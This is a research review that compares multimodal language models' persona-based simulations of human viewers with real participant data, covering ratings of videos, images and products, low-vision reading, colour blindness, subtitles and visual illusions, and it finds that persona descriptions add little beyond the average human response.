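For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, 673 American adults each watched two Instagram videos, picked at random from a set of 120. The videos lasted 45 seconds on average. Participants rated each video on 17 seven-point scales, such as "boring" to "exciting", and the average of the 17 ratings measures how strongly the video stirred the viewer. They also reported their age, gender, ethnicity, education and income, and answered eight questions about how much they seek out new sensations, such as whether they would like to try bungee jumping. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni then predicted each participant's ratings from their profile and the videos they had watched.

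Agreement with the real participants was only .14 for both models, about half the .29 between two people with matching profiles. Gemini's ratings were off by an average of 1.27 points and Qwen's by 1.12. Neither model did better than giving the human average of 3.5 every time, which would have been off by about 1.1 points on average if the real ratings follow a bell curve.

Gemini simulated some kinds of people much better than others:

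| Agreement with real participants | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Men | .22 | .16 |
| Women | .07 | .15 |
| Under 39 | .24 | .16 |
| 39 and over | .05 | .13 |
| Seek new sensations more | .22 | .13 |
| Seek new sensations less | .02 | .14 |

Each of these groups had more than 300 people, so a difference of .19, like the one between Gemini's two age groups, is about 2.5 times its standard error and is probably not all due to chance. A researcher who used Gemini to test a health video on viewers over 39 would learn almost nothing about which of them the video would move.

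#### An invented age gap and a weakened gender gap

The real participants' ratings did not differ significantly by age, but both models gave significantly higher ratings when the profile described someone under 39. Women found the videos more stirring than men did, and both models understated this difference. Further tests confirmed that the simulated gaps differed from the real ones, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for sensation seeking.

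The age result agrees with a larger study that compared groups instead of matching each simulated viewer with a real one. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, 17 models rated how pleasant 900 images were, answering as a young, middle-aged or older adult. Sixteen gave lower ratings on average as an older adult than as a young one. Models and people differed most on 54 images that were pleasant but had sensitive content. The models rated these 0.85 points lower as an older adult, on a seven-point scale, while real older participants rated them 0.44 points higher than younger ones did.

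That study also tested whether the models predicted which images divide the generations. After the researchers allowed for how pleasant each image was, the models' age differences correlated with people's at between −.03 and .09, when a perfect prediction would have reached about .60. But the models' age differences correlated with each other's at .43. They seem to share an idea of what older people like, and it has little to do with what older people said. (Only 41 of the 822 participants were 60 or over, so the estimates for the oldest viewers are rough.)

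#### What the shuffled profiles show

Shuffling the profiles cut Gemini's agreement to .02 but Qwen's only to .12, and the researchers conclude that Gemini is more sensitive to profiles. Qwen's agreement stayed higher because nearly all of it came from the videos, and the profiles had little effect on its judgements.

Gemini's result is harder to explain. Its simulated viewers still watched the same videos as the real ones, so the shuffle shouldn't have affected its ability to predict which videos people find exciting. The profiles contained little information to lose, since they added only 2.6 percentage points of explained variance in the random-forest test, equivalent to a correlation of about .16. The shuffle also shouldn't have changed Gemini's average rating, because participants had watched randomly chosen videos, so the original pairing of profiles with videos was already random.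 But the average fell from 2.67 to 2.50, a statistically significant change. Something else may have differed between the two runs, and it could also explain part of the drop in agreement.

#### Examples, reasoning and understanding

Three worked examples raised agreement for both models but reduced the average error only for Gemini, from 1.27 to 1.17. Step-by-step reasoning increased the error to 1.41 for Gemini and 1.31 for Qwen.

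The models' reasoning showed that they broadly understood the videos. One described a man in a white lab coat dancing to hip-hop while he washed his hands, and noted that the video was meant to be both educational and funny. The researchers therefore doubt that poor comprehension explains the low agreement. Their argument is more convincing for Gemini than for Qwen, which they ran in a compressed form on videos shrunk to 168 by 112 pixels. At that size a model can detect that a man is dancing but may miss much of what makes a video striking.

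### Ratings of photographs and paintings

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad used the same design to study taste in pictures. They had Qwen2-VL-7B produce one simulated rating for each of about 279,000 real ratings of photographs (PARA and EVA) and paintings (LAPIS). Unlike the video study, theirs included a prompt without a persona.

The cards made almost no difference to accuracy on individual ratings. After calibration, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was .126 with cards and .122 without them on PARA, .156 and .155 on EVA, and .212 and .216 on LAPIS. This is unsurprising, because regressions on the same profiles had failed to predict how new raters differ from the average.

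The image means show more clearly what calibration and the cards each contributed:

| Average error in image means (0 to 1) | PARA | EVA | LAPIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona cards, uncalibrated | .182 | .110 | .161 |
| Persona-free, uncalibrated | .127 | .124 | .174 |
| Average human rating every time | .103 | .081 | .105 |
| Persona cards, calibrated | .062 | .063 | .073 |
| Persona-free, calibrated | .056 | .061 | .079 |

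Before calibration, the prompts with and without persona cards were both less accurate than a constant prediction on all three collections. Calibration reduced the error of the prompt with persona cards by 42 to 66%. After both were calibrated, the prompt without persona cards was more accurate on photographs, and the one with them was more accurate on paintings.

These last differences are statistically clear because the collections contain thousands of images, but they are tiny. On the raters' own scales, the persona-free prompt was better by about 0.02 points out of 5 on PARA and 0.03 out of 10 on EVA, and the persona prompt was better by about 0.65 points out of 100 on LAPIS.

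The cards were unlikely to help much with photographs, because they often didn't change the model's score. On 42 to 53% of the photographs in PARA and EVA, every simulated viewer gave the same score. Adding more viewers who give that same score doesn't change the panel's average.

PARA and EVA also recorded ratings of particular aspects, such as composition and light. Across these ratings and the overall ratings from all three collections, the persona-free prompt was more accurate on 9 of 16 measures and the persona prompt on 2, with no detectable difference on the other 5. The 9 included how much viewers liked a photograph's content and whether they would share it. Personal taste should matter most for those two questions, so the persona cards were most likely to help there.

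#### Why the gain on paintings is hard to credit to the cards

The two prompts for paintings differ in more than the persona card. The persona prompt asks the model to play a role and mentions that some people love abstract art while others like only figurative work. The persona-free prompt says only that tastes differ widely. A model might therefore rate an abstract painting differently after reading the persona prompt, whoever the card describes.

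Averaging could also have helped the persona prompts. The model gave varied answers across a painting's 23 or so cards, and the average of several different answers is often more accurate than any one of them. The persona-free prompt produced nearly the same answer every time, so averaging did not improve its accuracy. Researchers could isolate the effect of the cards by keeping the role-play wording and swapping the cards between raters.

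The contrast between paintings and photographs may come from differences in the prompts. The model gave each painting one overall rating on a fine scale, but it rated six or nine aspects of each photograph at once, on coarser scales.

A fourth collection, of votes between pairs of AI-generated images, shows how a simulated panel can look better than it is. The simulated majority matched the real one on 65.9% of pairs, compared with 60.0% for a rule that ignored the images and always picked the one from the more popular image generator. But when Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad simulated half of the voters and compared the result with the other half, the model matched on 61.9% of pairs and the rule on 61.5%. Two halves of the real crowd matched each other on 67.3%, so the model had some room to improve.

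#### Gaps between groups of viewers

The next table shows how well the simulated gaps between groups agreed with the gaps among real raters whose cards the model had not seen. The last column gives the expected score for a perfect prediction, which is well below 1 because the real gaps are noisy.

| Groups compared | Model | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| LAPIS, interest in art | .229 | .262 |
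| LAPIS, nationality | .021 | .231 |
| LAPIS, age | −.008 | .056 |
| PARA, photography experience | .034 | .195 |
| PARA, art experience | .018 | .154 |
| PARA, age | .000 | .244 |
| EVA, photographic level | −.126 | no estimate |
| EVA, age | −.033 | .433 |

After correction for multiple tests, four of the eight scores differed significantly from zero, and two of those were negative. The only clear success was interest in art, but nearly all of that score came from predicting that people interested in art rate paintings higher in general (the centered score was only .032).

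The model failed more clearly on EVA, because the real age gaps there were the most repeatable of all. Among real viewers, people aged 21 to 25 rated more harshly than younger or older people, and amateur photographers rated more harshly than people with less or more experience. The model's ratings instead rose with age and with experience, and they varied by age only about a twelfth as much as real ratings did. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad suspect that the prompt is the cause, since it encourages the model to let a viewer's traits affect their generosity. A model could follow that instruction just by giving higher ratings for older viewers.

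They also tried predicting the gaps with a lookup table of average gaps, measured on other raters and other images. It matched or beat the model on seven of the eight tests. On interest in art, for example, the table scored .245 and the model .233 on the same comparisons. The table used no information about the images. The model's calibration had also used human ratings, so the model didn't need less data than the table.

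#### Comments and suggested edits

The simulated viewers' comments would have given a much better impression. On EVA, where the ratings reversed the real differences, the word classifier could still guess a persona's photographic level with a score of .70. It scored the same for interest in art on LAPIS, and .58 for art experience on PARA. Removing every word that also appeared on a card barely changed the scores. (That check tested little on EVA, where such words occurred in only 0.3% of comments.)

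Designers might still value such comments as advice, so Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad had simulated viewers direct the editing of 100 photographs:

1. Ten simulated viewers each named the one change they most wanted.
2. The model combined their requests into a single instruction.
3. An image editor produced three versions of the photograph from that instruction.
4. An automatic scorer, which predicts average aesthetic ratings, kept the best version if it beat the best so far.

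With the simulated viewers, the photographs gained 0.170 points after ten rounds, on the scorer's scale of about 1 to 10. Repeating one fixed instruction to improve the image gained 0.164. The difference of 0.006 has a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.034, so the simulated viewers had no detectable benefit, although they needed 110 extra model calls per photograph. Cycling through eight generic instructions, regardless of the photograph, gained 0.187. Most of the improvement probably came from picking the best of 30 attempts.

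Some of the advice was bad. All ten viewers of one cat photograph advised removing the cat's green eyes to make it look more natural. The editor painted flat cartoon eyes on it, and the scorer kept that version, which scored 0.023 higher.

This test also has a weakness, because the scorer predicts general taste and would not have rewarded the simulated viewers for suggesting something that only art lovers would appreciate. No person judged any of the edits.

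All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024, with greedy decoding and one set of prompts. A larger model, or the same model with its full probabilities used instead of greedy decoding, might distinguish viewers better.

### More capable models

*XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. Newer models have since replaced these, but all three are far more capable than Qwen2-VL-7B. The data came from 129 people, mostly Japanese and Chinese, who each rated more than 600 images of art, fashion and landscapes from 1 to 7. The models received each person's age, gender, education and nationality, their training and interest in the three subjects, and their answers to ten personality questions. The prompt addressed the model as a researcher who predicts how a particular individual will rate an image, and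 did not ask it to role-play that person.

The table shows how well each set of predictions ranked the images for one person, as an average correlation over all 129 people:

| | Art | Fashion | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .32 | .21 | .29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .33 | .14 | .28 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | .29 | .16 | .27 |
| Trained model, no profile | .47 | .34 | .47 |
| The same person, rating again | .57 | .58 | .59 |

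The fourth row shows a conventional image model that Hayashi and colleagues trained on other people's ratings from the same study. It makes the same prediction for everyone, yet it beat all three language models in every subject. Only this model had access to human ratings, so the comparison shows the value of such data more than the failure of profiles. The last row shows how well people repeated their own ratings, which was far from perfectly. This sets a useful limit, because no profile can be expected to predict a person's ratings better than that person does.

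Hayashi and colleagues did not ask the language models to predict an individual's ratings without a profile, which would have shown directly whether the profiles helped. They did ask the models to estimate the spread of ratings that about 13 ordinary people would give each image. The averages of these estimates correlated with the real image means at .57 to .59. Two raters in this study agreed with each other at only about .22, so by a rough calculation the same estimates would correlate with a single person's ratings at about .30. The predictions that used profiles had average correlations of .24 to .28.

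So the models might have done at least as well by ignoring the profile and estimating what people in general think. Part of the difference may come from the format, because a group estimate can be an average such as 4.3, while an individual prediction has to be a whole number. The models were also at a disadvantage with landscapes because they received a single frame, while the people had watched one-minute walking videos.

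Perhaps the profiles contained the wrong kind of facts. Two people with the same personality scores may react differently to a sad picture because one of them is already having a bad day. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) could test this because its data included each rater's emotional state at the start of the session. The ratings covered 480 AI-generated images designed to evoke emotions such as awe, disgust and joy. For every human rating, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made one prediction from the rater's age, gender and country, one from their emotional state, and one from both.

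This information had only small and inconsistent effects compared with a prompt about the average person. When asked about the average person, the six models that Nowicki and colleagues tested on these images gave ratings that correlated with human averages at .82. As with the photographs, the models predicted the typical reaction well but improved little when given information about the viewer.

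### Simulated consumers

The most favourable result for personas comes from market research. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) simulated 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. The researchers work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, which makes such products. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the demographics of one real respondent at a time and an image of the product concept. The image was a slide with a written description and often a picture, so the text mattered at least as much as the visual content.

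#### Turning a sentence into a rating

When Maier and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models nearly always answered 3, while most real people answered 4 or 5. They therefore had the models say in a sentence or two how likely they were to buy the product, and converted the text into a rating. The method compares the embedding of the answer with the embeddings of five reference statements, which range from a very unlikely purchase to a very likely one. In this invented example, the answer is "I'd probably buy it":

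| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference statement | .50 | .52 | .56 | .60 | .58 |
| Minus the lowest similarity | 0 | .02 | .06 | .10 | .08 |
| Divided by the total (.26) | 0 | .08 | .23 | .38 | .31 |

The last row is a set of probabilities, with a mean rating of 3.9. Maier and colleagues averaged the results over six sets of reference statements, then over all the simulated consumers in a survey.

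Two measures compare the simulated surveys with the real ones. *Correlation attainment* shows how well the models ranked the 57 products. It is the correlation between simulated and real average ratings, divided by the correlation between two random halves of the real respondents. *Distribution similarity* compares the shares of simulated and real respondents who chose each rating, where 1 means the shares are identical.

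| Model and method | Correlation attainment | Distribution similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, number | 82% | .26 |
| GPT-4o, converted text | 90% | .88 |
| Gemini, number | 80% | .39 |
| Gemini, converted text | 91% | .80 |
| Gemini, converted text, no demographics | 16% | .91 |

An attainment of 90% is impressive, but the maximum is above 100%. If two halves of the respondents correlate at .80, a perfect prediction would correlate with either half at .89 (the square root of .80), an attainment of about 112%. For comparison, a conventional model that Maier and colleagues trained on half of the surveys, using demographics and a few product features, reached 65% on the other half.

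Replacing the slide with its text lowered GPT-4o's attainment from 90% to 82% and Gemini's from 91% to 73%. However, GPT-4o did better with text alone when it answered with a number.

#### What the demographics contributed

The last row of the table looks like strong evidence for personas. Without demographics, Gemini rated almost every product close to 4, near the real averages, but ranked the products little better than at random. With the best single set of reference statements, the drop was smaller but still large, from 92% to 50%. Maier and colleagues suggest that a model without a detailed persona rates everything positively and makes little use of the information on the slide.

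This result is very different from the one for photographs, where a persona-free prompt ranked among the best options. But it doesn't show that the personas were accurate. Telling a model that it is a 45-year-old with money worries may make it more critical of expensive or implausible products, whether or not the real respondent had them. Each product also had its own respondents, so differences between the surveys in age or income could have helped the models rank the products. Shuffling the profiles within each survey, and then between surveys, would help separate these explanations.

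The models reproduced the real differences between groups for some characteristics. Real people's purchase intent was highest in middle age, and GPT-4o reproduced this pattern, while Gemini reproduced only the lower ratings from young people. Both models gave lower ratings for personas with budget problems, as real people with budget problems did. They did less well on gender and region, where the real differences were small, and did not consistently reproduce the differences between ethnic groups. Maier and colleagues advise caution when analysing any subgroup.

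These gaps are averages over all 57 products. They show that the models reproduced poorer people's lower inclination to buy, which is useful but not hard to guess. A company that wants to know which toothpaste would appeal to poorer customers needs the gap for each product. Although every simulated consumer had a real counterpart, Maier and colleagues compared whole surveys, so their results don't show whether the simulated consumers who gave high ratings were the counterparts of the real ones who did.

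The realistic distributions are weaker evidence than they appear. In the worked example, one sentence produces ratings with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the survey would still show that spread if all 300 simulated consumers wrote the same sentence. Gemini's distribution was closest to the real one when it was given no demographics, and so had nothing to tell its consumers apart. The method corrects the shape of the overall distribution, but it can't restore missing variation between simulated people. Maier and colleagues also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the distributions might match less well on new products.

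Other consumer research has been less encouraging about differences between groups. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes clear limits in two earlier studies that used GPT models. In one, the model could not meaningfully reproduce how preferences differ between demographic groups. In the other, the model could match people's brand preferences only when the prompt described individual attributes. Industry tests have also found that accuracy falls as the target group gets narrower.

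#### Reasons that repeat the advertisement

Maier and colleagues regard the simulated respondents' written answers as a further benefit, because they were much richer than the real respondents' comments, which were often as short as "It's good". Richer comments aren't necessarily more accurate. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), who work for the company Kairosity, tested this in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* with 94 women in India, who each rated three sunscreen concepts and explained their ratings. They had language models code each explanation for seven kinds of reason, such as price, safety and trust in the product's claims. Each reason could count for buying, against it, or not at all.

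Adding a woman's real reasons to her profile and the product's features substantially improved predictions of how likely she was to buy the product. The simulated reasons were less reliable. They sounded plausible but often repeated selling points from the product description instead of giving what the real respondent had cared about. For example, one of the three sunscreens was a Korean luxury product that cost 1,299 rupees, more than twice the price of the cheapest. A simulated shopper might praise its Korean origins when the real one had rejected it for its price.

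The comparison probably overstates how well the real reasons predict the ratings. The women wrote their explanations after giving their ratings, so someone who had just chosen 1 would naturally list objections, which would then "predict" the 1. Still, the simulated reasons echo the product description, and a company that used them to revise the sunscreen could end up improving the packaging when it needed to cut the price.

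## Experiments that describe a visual limit or apply it to the image

Most of the simulated viewers so far differ in taste, attitudes or background, which researchers can only describe to a model in words. But some respondent types also differ in what they can see or hear. A researcher can state a visual limit in a persona prompt ("your eyesight is 20/165"), or leave out the persona and blur the image to match.

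Comparing a described visual limit with the same limit applied to the image allows a more precise test of personas. If a model makes human-like mistakes on a blurred photograph but not when a persona describes the same blur, then the model can make those mistakes but the description did not produce them. Many of these tasks also have right answers, so researchers can count errors instead of comparing opinions.

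Chen, who works at Netflix, used this approach to test Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Gemini, Opus and Sol for short) and several open models. The tests cover blurred photographs, reading with low vision, colour blindness, subtitles and optical illusions.

### Blurred photographs

Four people with normal vision provided the human data for the blur test. They saw greyscale photographs at eight levels of blur, each photograph for a fifth of a second, and chose which of 16 kinds of object it showed. Chen gave 14 models either the blurred photographs, or the clean ones together with a persona whose eyesight matched the blur. A person with 20/165 eyesight sees at 20 feet what most people can see at 165.

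With photographs blurred to the equivalent of 20/165 eyesight, people named 59% of the objects correctly and Gemini named 61%. When Gemini received the clean photographs and a persona with 20/165 eyesight, it named 98 to 99% correctly. At the strongest blur, equivalent to 20/940, people did no better than guessing (about 6%), but models with the matching persona named 84 to 98% of the objects correctly.

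The description did not change accuracy in any of the 14 models, by Chen's strict definition of "no effect", though the models did report lower confidence. Chen also gave Gemini differently worded personas, eight examples of human answers, and instructions to reason step by step, but none of these changed the result. Describing visual noise or four other kinds of image change did not work either.

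Blurring the photographs made every model less accurate, and seven of them, including Gemini, Opus and Sol, lost as much accuracy as people did. The models did not always fail on the same photographs as people, but people also differed from each other. Agreement about which photographs were hard was at most .35 between a model and people, compared with .40 between two people, where 0 is chance.

The human observers were sighted people who had a fifth of a second to look. People who live with blurred vision and can take their time might recognise more, so the test doesn't show how many objects a persona with low vision should miss. But blurring the image easily produced an effect that describing the visual limit did not.

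#### Looking inside the models

A persona might affect how a model processes a photograph without changing its final answer, so Chen examined the probabilities in several open models. In four of them, the probability of the correct object was .94 to .95 both with and without the blur persona. Strongly blurring the photograph lowered that probability to between .05 and .10. So the decoding method wasn't hiding a small shift in the probabilities.

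Chen then looked at earlier stages of the process in three models. A VLM processes an image and its prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A *linear probe* predicts some fact, such as which object is in a photograph, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers choose the weights that give the best predictions, then test the probe on new photographs. If its predictions are still accurate, the hidden states contain that information.

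The probes identified the object equally well with and without the blur persona, even though Chen put the persona before the image so that it could affect how the model processed the image. Real blur removed most of the information about what the object was. A second probe measured how blurred the photograph was. Its reading rose with real blur, but the increase from describing the same blur was at most 17% as large in one model, 8% in another and 4% in the third.

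To check that these probes could detect the effects of text at all, Chen told the models to name a different object from the one in the photograph. This changed 82 to 99% of the answers, and the probes detected the change.

The three models were small (8 to 12 billion parameters), and researchers outside the companies can't inspect Gemini, Opus or Sol in this way. A model could also simulate someone with poor eyesight without losing information, by recognising the object, working out that the person would miss it, and giving a wrong answer. The unchanged probabilities show that the models Chen inspected did not do this.

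### Reading with low vision

In *Simulating Visibility and Reading Performance in Low Vision*, Xiong, Lei and colleagues (2021) measured the eyesight and reading of 58 people with low vision, a visual impairment that glasses can't fully correct. Chen wrote persona cards for 56 of them. The letter-chart scores on these cards don't always match the smallest print people can read. Someone with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, may recognise a single letter but fail to read a sentence printed at the same size.

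Each simulated reader had to copy 24 sentences, with stated print sizes ranging from very large to very small. The prompt gave the print size as a number, while the image always showed the sentence at the same legible size. The model therefore had to work out when its reader would fail, which tests reasoning about a reader more than it tests seeing.

Without a persona, Gemini, Opus and Sol copied every sentence. With one, they mostly stopped at the print size matching the persona's letter-chart score. Gemini stopped within one chart line of that score for 50 of the 56 readers. None of the three models predicted people's reading limits better than simply using the letter-chart score as the limit.

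The cards contained enough information to do better. Chen used a regression on the three facts on the cards (letter-chart score, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis) to predict how far each reader's limit would be from their score. The predictions correlated with the real differences at .38 for readers the regression had not been fitted to. The models' highest correlation was .20. With only 56 readers, its margin of error is about .26, so it is not distinguishable from zero, and the best model may not be worse than the regression. The regression was also fitted to data from the other 55 readers, whereas the models were given only the card. But all three models had readers with macular disease read smaller print than the real readers could, a mistake that general medical knowledge could have prevented.

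#### Filtering the text

Chen also tried a filter that removes the detail a reader with a given letter-chart score and contrast sensitivity can't see. In five of seven models, the average reading limit on filtered sentences was within about one chart line of people's. For individual readers, though, the filter was one to two lines less accurate than the simple rule in all seven models. The filter can't reproduce damage that the two measurements don't detect, such as a blind spot in the centre of someone's vision.

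Other research also finds that filtering works fairly well for average readers. *Assessment of newly designed fonts for visual accessibility* (Legge, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested sighted young adults and eleven text-reading models on sentences filtered to simulate 20/90 vision. For nine of the models, the filter increased the smallest readable print size by about as much as it did for people. Only two of those nine also matched people on which fonts were easiest to read, both with and without the filter. *VI-OCR*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that some models read degraded text better than people do. A designer would therefore have to check a model against human readers before using it to approve a sign.

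#### Describing ordinary pictures

The reading test relies on clinical measurements. Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Not There Yet*, asked 40 people with low vision to describe their sight in their own words as well as give their diagnosis. The participants then described up to 25 pictures of things like food and living rooms, and answered multiple-choice questions about objects, colours and numbers of people. GPT-4o answered the same questions as each participant:

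| Information in the prompt | Agreement with the participant |
|---|---|
| Full vision | .59 |
| Unspecified visual impairment | .59 |
| Participant's diagnosis | .59 |
| Participant's detailed description of their sight | .59 |
| Participant's answers about other pictures only | .59 |
| Description of sight and answers about one other picture (best version) | .70 |
| No vision (and no picture) | .35 |

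The repeated .59 is roughly what a model would score if it ignored the persona. Participants answered 60% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 94% correctly when told it was sighted. It and a participant would therefore both be right on about .94 × .60, or 56%, of the questions, and they would agree on a few more by making the same mistake or both saying they couldn't tell.

GPT-4o's descriptions were also too good. One included a disclaimer that specific details could not be identified, but then listed round shapes that might be plates, a tiled background and possible utensils. The descriptions were more cautious when the prompt included the participant's answers about another picture. Including nine such examples worked no better than including one.

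An example may help because it shows how often the participant says "I can't tell", which would be very useful to know given that individual accuracy ranged from 0 to 99%. Natalie and colleagues did not report a comparison with a simple rule, such as answering "I can't tell" for every participant who did so in most of their example answers. But examples alone left agreement at .59, so GPT-4o does not seem to have simply copied the pattern. Natalie and colleagues conclude that simulated viewers may help in early design work but should not replace people with low vision.

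### Colour blindness

Doctors test for colour blindness with Ishihara plates, on which coloured dots form a number. One plate shows an 8 to most people but a 3 to many with red–green colour blindness. Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*, asked six models to read 25 plates with normal vision and with three kinds of colour blindness. GPT-4o did best:

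| Vision stated in the prompt | Correct answers, GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Normal | 90.5% |
| Red-blind | 23.6% |
| Green-blind | 5.9% |
| Blue-blind | 71.4% |

The 5.9% score for green-blind viewers reflects one correct plate out of 17, the one on which everyone should see a 12. None of the other five models scored above 12% for red-blind or green-blind viewers, though some could hardly read the plates with normal vision either.

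Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues conclude that models fall back on normal colour vision. This describes GPT-4o's green-blind answers well but not its red-blind ones. Thirteen plates show a number to both people with normal vision and red-blind people. The red-blind persona changed GPT-4o's answer on nine of these, but only two of the new answers were right. Blue-blind viewers should read these plates just as people with normal vision do, so the result for them also suggests that naming a condition disrupts the answers.

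Examples and explanations of the condition did not consistently help. Asking the five open models what number a red-blind viewer would probably see did not consistently help either, raising accuracy to 18% at most. The test's medical key supplied the correct answers, and no colour-blind people took part.

#### Sorting colours

Chen used a different test, in which people arrange 15 coloured caps in order of hue. Each type of colour blindness produces a characteristic pattern of mistakes. The standard for comparison was the average pattern of 39 colour-blind people (12 red-blind, 23 green-blind and 4 blue-blind). Models sorted 20 random layouts for each type, and a layout counted as correct if the mistakes followed the pattern for that type:

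| Method | Correct, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No persona | 0 |
| Persona, Sol | 13 |
| Persona, Gemini | 37 |
| Persona, Opus | 44 |
| The green-blind order every time | 20 |
| The textbook order for each type | 60 |
| Changed colours, no persona | 54–59 |

Chen recoloured the caps to match what each type of viewer sees, so the models only had to sort the colours they were shown.

The personas of Gemini and Opus were both right for all 20 green-blind layouts. For the blue-blind layouts, Gemini's were right 15 times and Opus's 17. For the red-blind ones, Gemini's were right only 2 times and Opus's 7, because they usually gave the green-blind order instead. The models seem to have learned what colour-blind people in general get wrong without reliably distinguishing the two red–green types.

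The high scores for changed colours are not very surprising, because the recolouring method already models which colours each type of viewer can distinguish. Any VLM that can sort colours should therefore do well. Chen had no data on how individual viewers sorted the caps, so a high score means only that a model reproduced a typical pattern.

### Subtitles and preferences

The subtitle test is the closest of Chen's tests to an opinion survey, because viewers state preferences and no answer is correct. The human data came from 88 to 94 viewers per task, in five groups that differed in native language (English, Polish or Spanish) and hearing. Each persona card listed one viewer's language, age, gender, level of English and hearing.

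One task comes from *Line breaks in subtitling* (Gerber-Morón and Szarkowska, 2018), which asked viewers to choose between two ways of splitting a subtitle. For example, "She lives in / the old house" keeps the phrase "the old house" together, while "She lives in the / old house" splits it. Across 30 subtitles, viewers chose the version that kept the phrase together 72% of the time.

Adding a viewer's persona changed how often a model agreed with that viewer by only −0.1 to +0.2 percentage points. The personas did about as well as always choosing the well-split version, which is what Opus's personas did. Gemini's and Sol's personas sometimes chose the other version, but rarely for the same subtitles as people did. Across subtitles, their choices correlated with people's at .14 or less, compared with .84 between two halves of the human sample.

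The simulated viewers showed almost no individual variation. One real viewer chose the well-split version only 23% of the time, while others always chose it. With Gemini and Sol, the spread between simulated viewers was 8 to 20 times smaller than between real ones, and with Opus it was zero. Sampling five answers per subtitle did not restore the variation. The facts on the cards did not predict which real viewers preferred well-split subtitles, so the cards gave the models no useful information about this preference. But a designer relying on the models' answers would wrongly conclude that viewers agree.

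A viewer's own choices were more informative than a persona. When the prompt included 10 of a viewer's choices, the models predicted the other 20 correctly 72 to 76% of the time, and Gemini and Opus reproduced the spread among human viewers. A simple predictor based on the same 10 choices was right 74% of the time. Removing only the persona from the prompt made no difference, so the improvement came from the viewer's choices.

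#### Differences between groups of viewers

All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 English viewers (52%). Every simulated viewer preferred two lines, and so did all three models without a persona. If Chen had tested only deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, the personas would have appeared to reproduce their preference perfectly, even though the models gave the same answer for everyone.

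Chen made 33 such comparisons between groups. Some were unfair because the model did not react to the difference between the clips even without a persona. For example, Gemini, Opus and Sol did not react to faster subtitles. Of the 22 fair comparisons for each model, 7 showed a clear difference between real groups, and no persona reproduced any of them. In most cases the simulated groups hardly differed, and in a few they differed in the wrong direction.

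The groups had only 9 to 27 viewers, so the sizes of the real differences are uncertain. Seven of the 22 comparisons looked clear, which is too many to explain by chance, since chance would produce about one.

Chen described deafness in words for this test and compared the results with those of the same model without a persona. Muting the clips would have been equivalent to blurring a photograph. Opus and Sol received only still frames, so they had no sound for any viewer. Gemini received sound and still preferred two lines for everyone, so the missing sound can't fully explain the result.

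### What models can estimate

The models that failed to apply a visual limit could often estimate its effect. Chen asked Gemini, Opus and Sol how accurately people with each level of eyesight would name the objects in the photographs. For illusions, the models estimated what percentage of adults would choose each answer. The human data on illusions came from 256 people who made quick judgements about ten kinds, such as which of two lines is longer when arrow-like fins distort their apparent length.

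The illusion effect is people's error rate when the surroundings mislead them, minus their error rate when the surroundings help. If people are wrong 40% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, the effect is 30 percentage points. The table gives each model's effect as a percentage of the human one:

| | Gemini | Opus | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, estimates for people | 80% | 98% | 82% |
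| Illusions, model's own answers | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Illusions, estimates for people | 85% | 76% | 65% |

The estimates also tended to be larger for the illusions that mislead people more, with correlations of .66 to .76 between the estimates and human errors. This agrees with the text surveys, in which models were more accurate when describing a group's opinions than when answering as its members.

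But some estimates were badly wrong, and researchers would need human data to identify them. Gemini and Sol predicted almost no effect for the Poggendorff illusion, which strongly misleads people. In this illusion, a slanted line passes behind a bar and seems not to line up on the other side. Opus and Gemini overestimated the effect of another illusion four- to fivefold. Estimates for individual blurred photographs were weaker than those for each level of eyesight, and recovered only 42 to 74% of the human loss.

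#### The persona that switched an illusion on

One persona produced human-like errors in Gemini. When Chen told it to answer as a young adult, its illusion effect rose from 20% to 84% of the human value, and it made errors on many of the same images as people did, with a correlation of .52. The same persona barely changed Opus's and Sol's answers, and giving the models different ages did not reproduce the real differences between age groups.

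Chen calls this recall of a known effect. The persona didn't change the image, and Gemini could already estimate which way people err, so it could have recognised the illusion and given the answer people usually give. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) describes models that answer this way, sticking to the familiar answer even when someone has altered the figure so that the two sizes really differ.

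Newer results suggest another possibility, that telling Gemini to answer as a young adult made it report how the lines look instead of how long they are. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, asked two Claude models about new drawings of 25 illusions. Asked which line is *actually* longer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Asked which line *looks* longer, it gave that answer 87 to 89% of the time, even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal.

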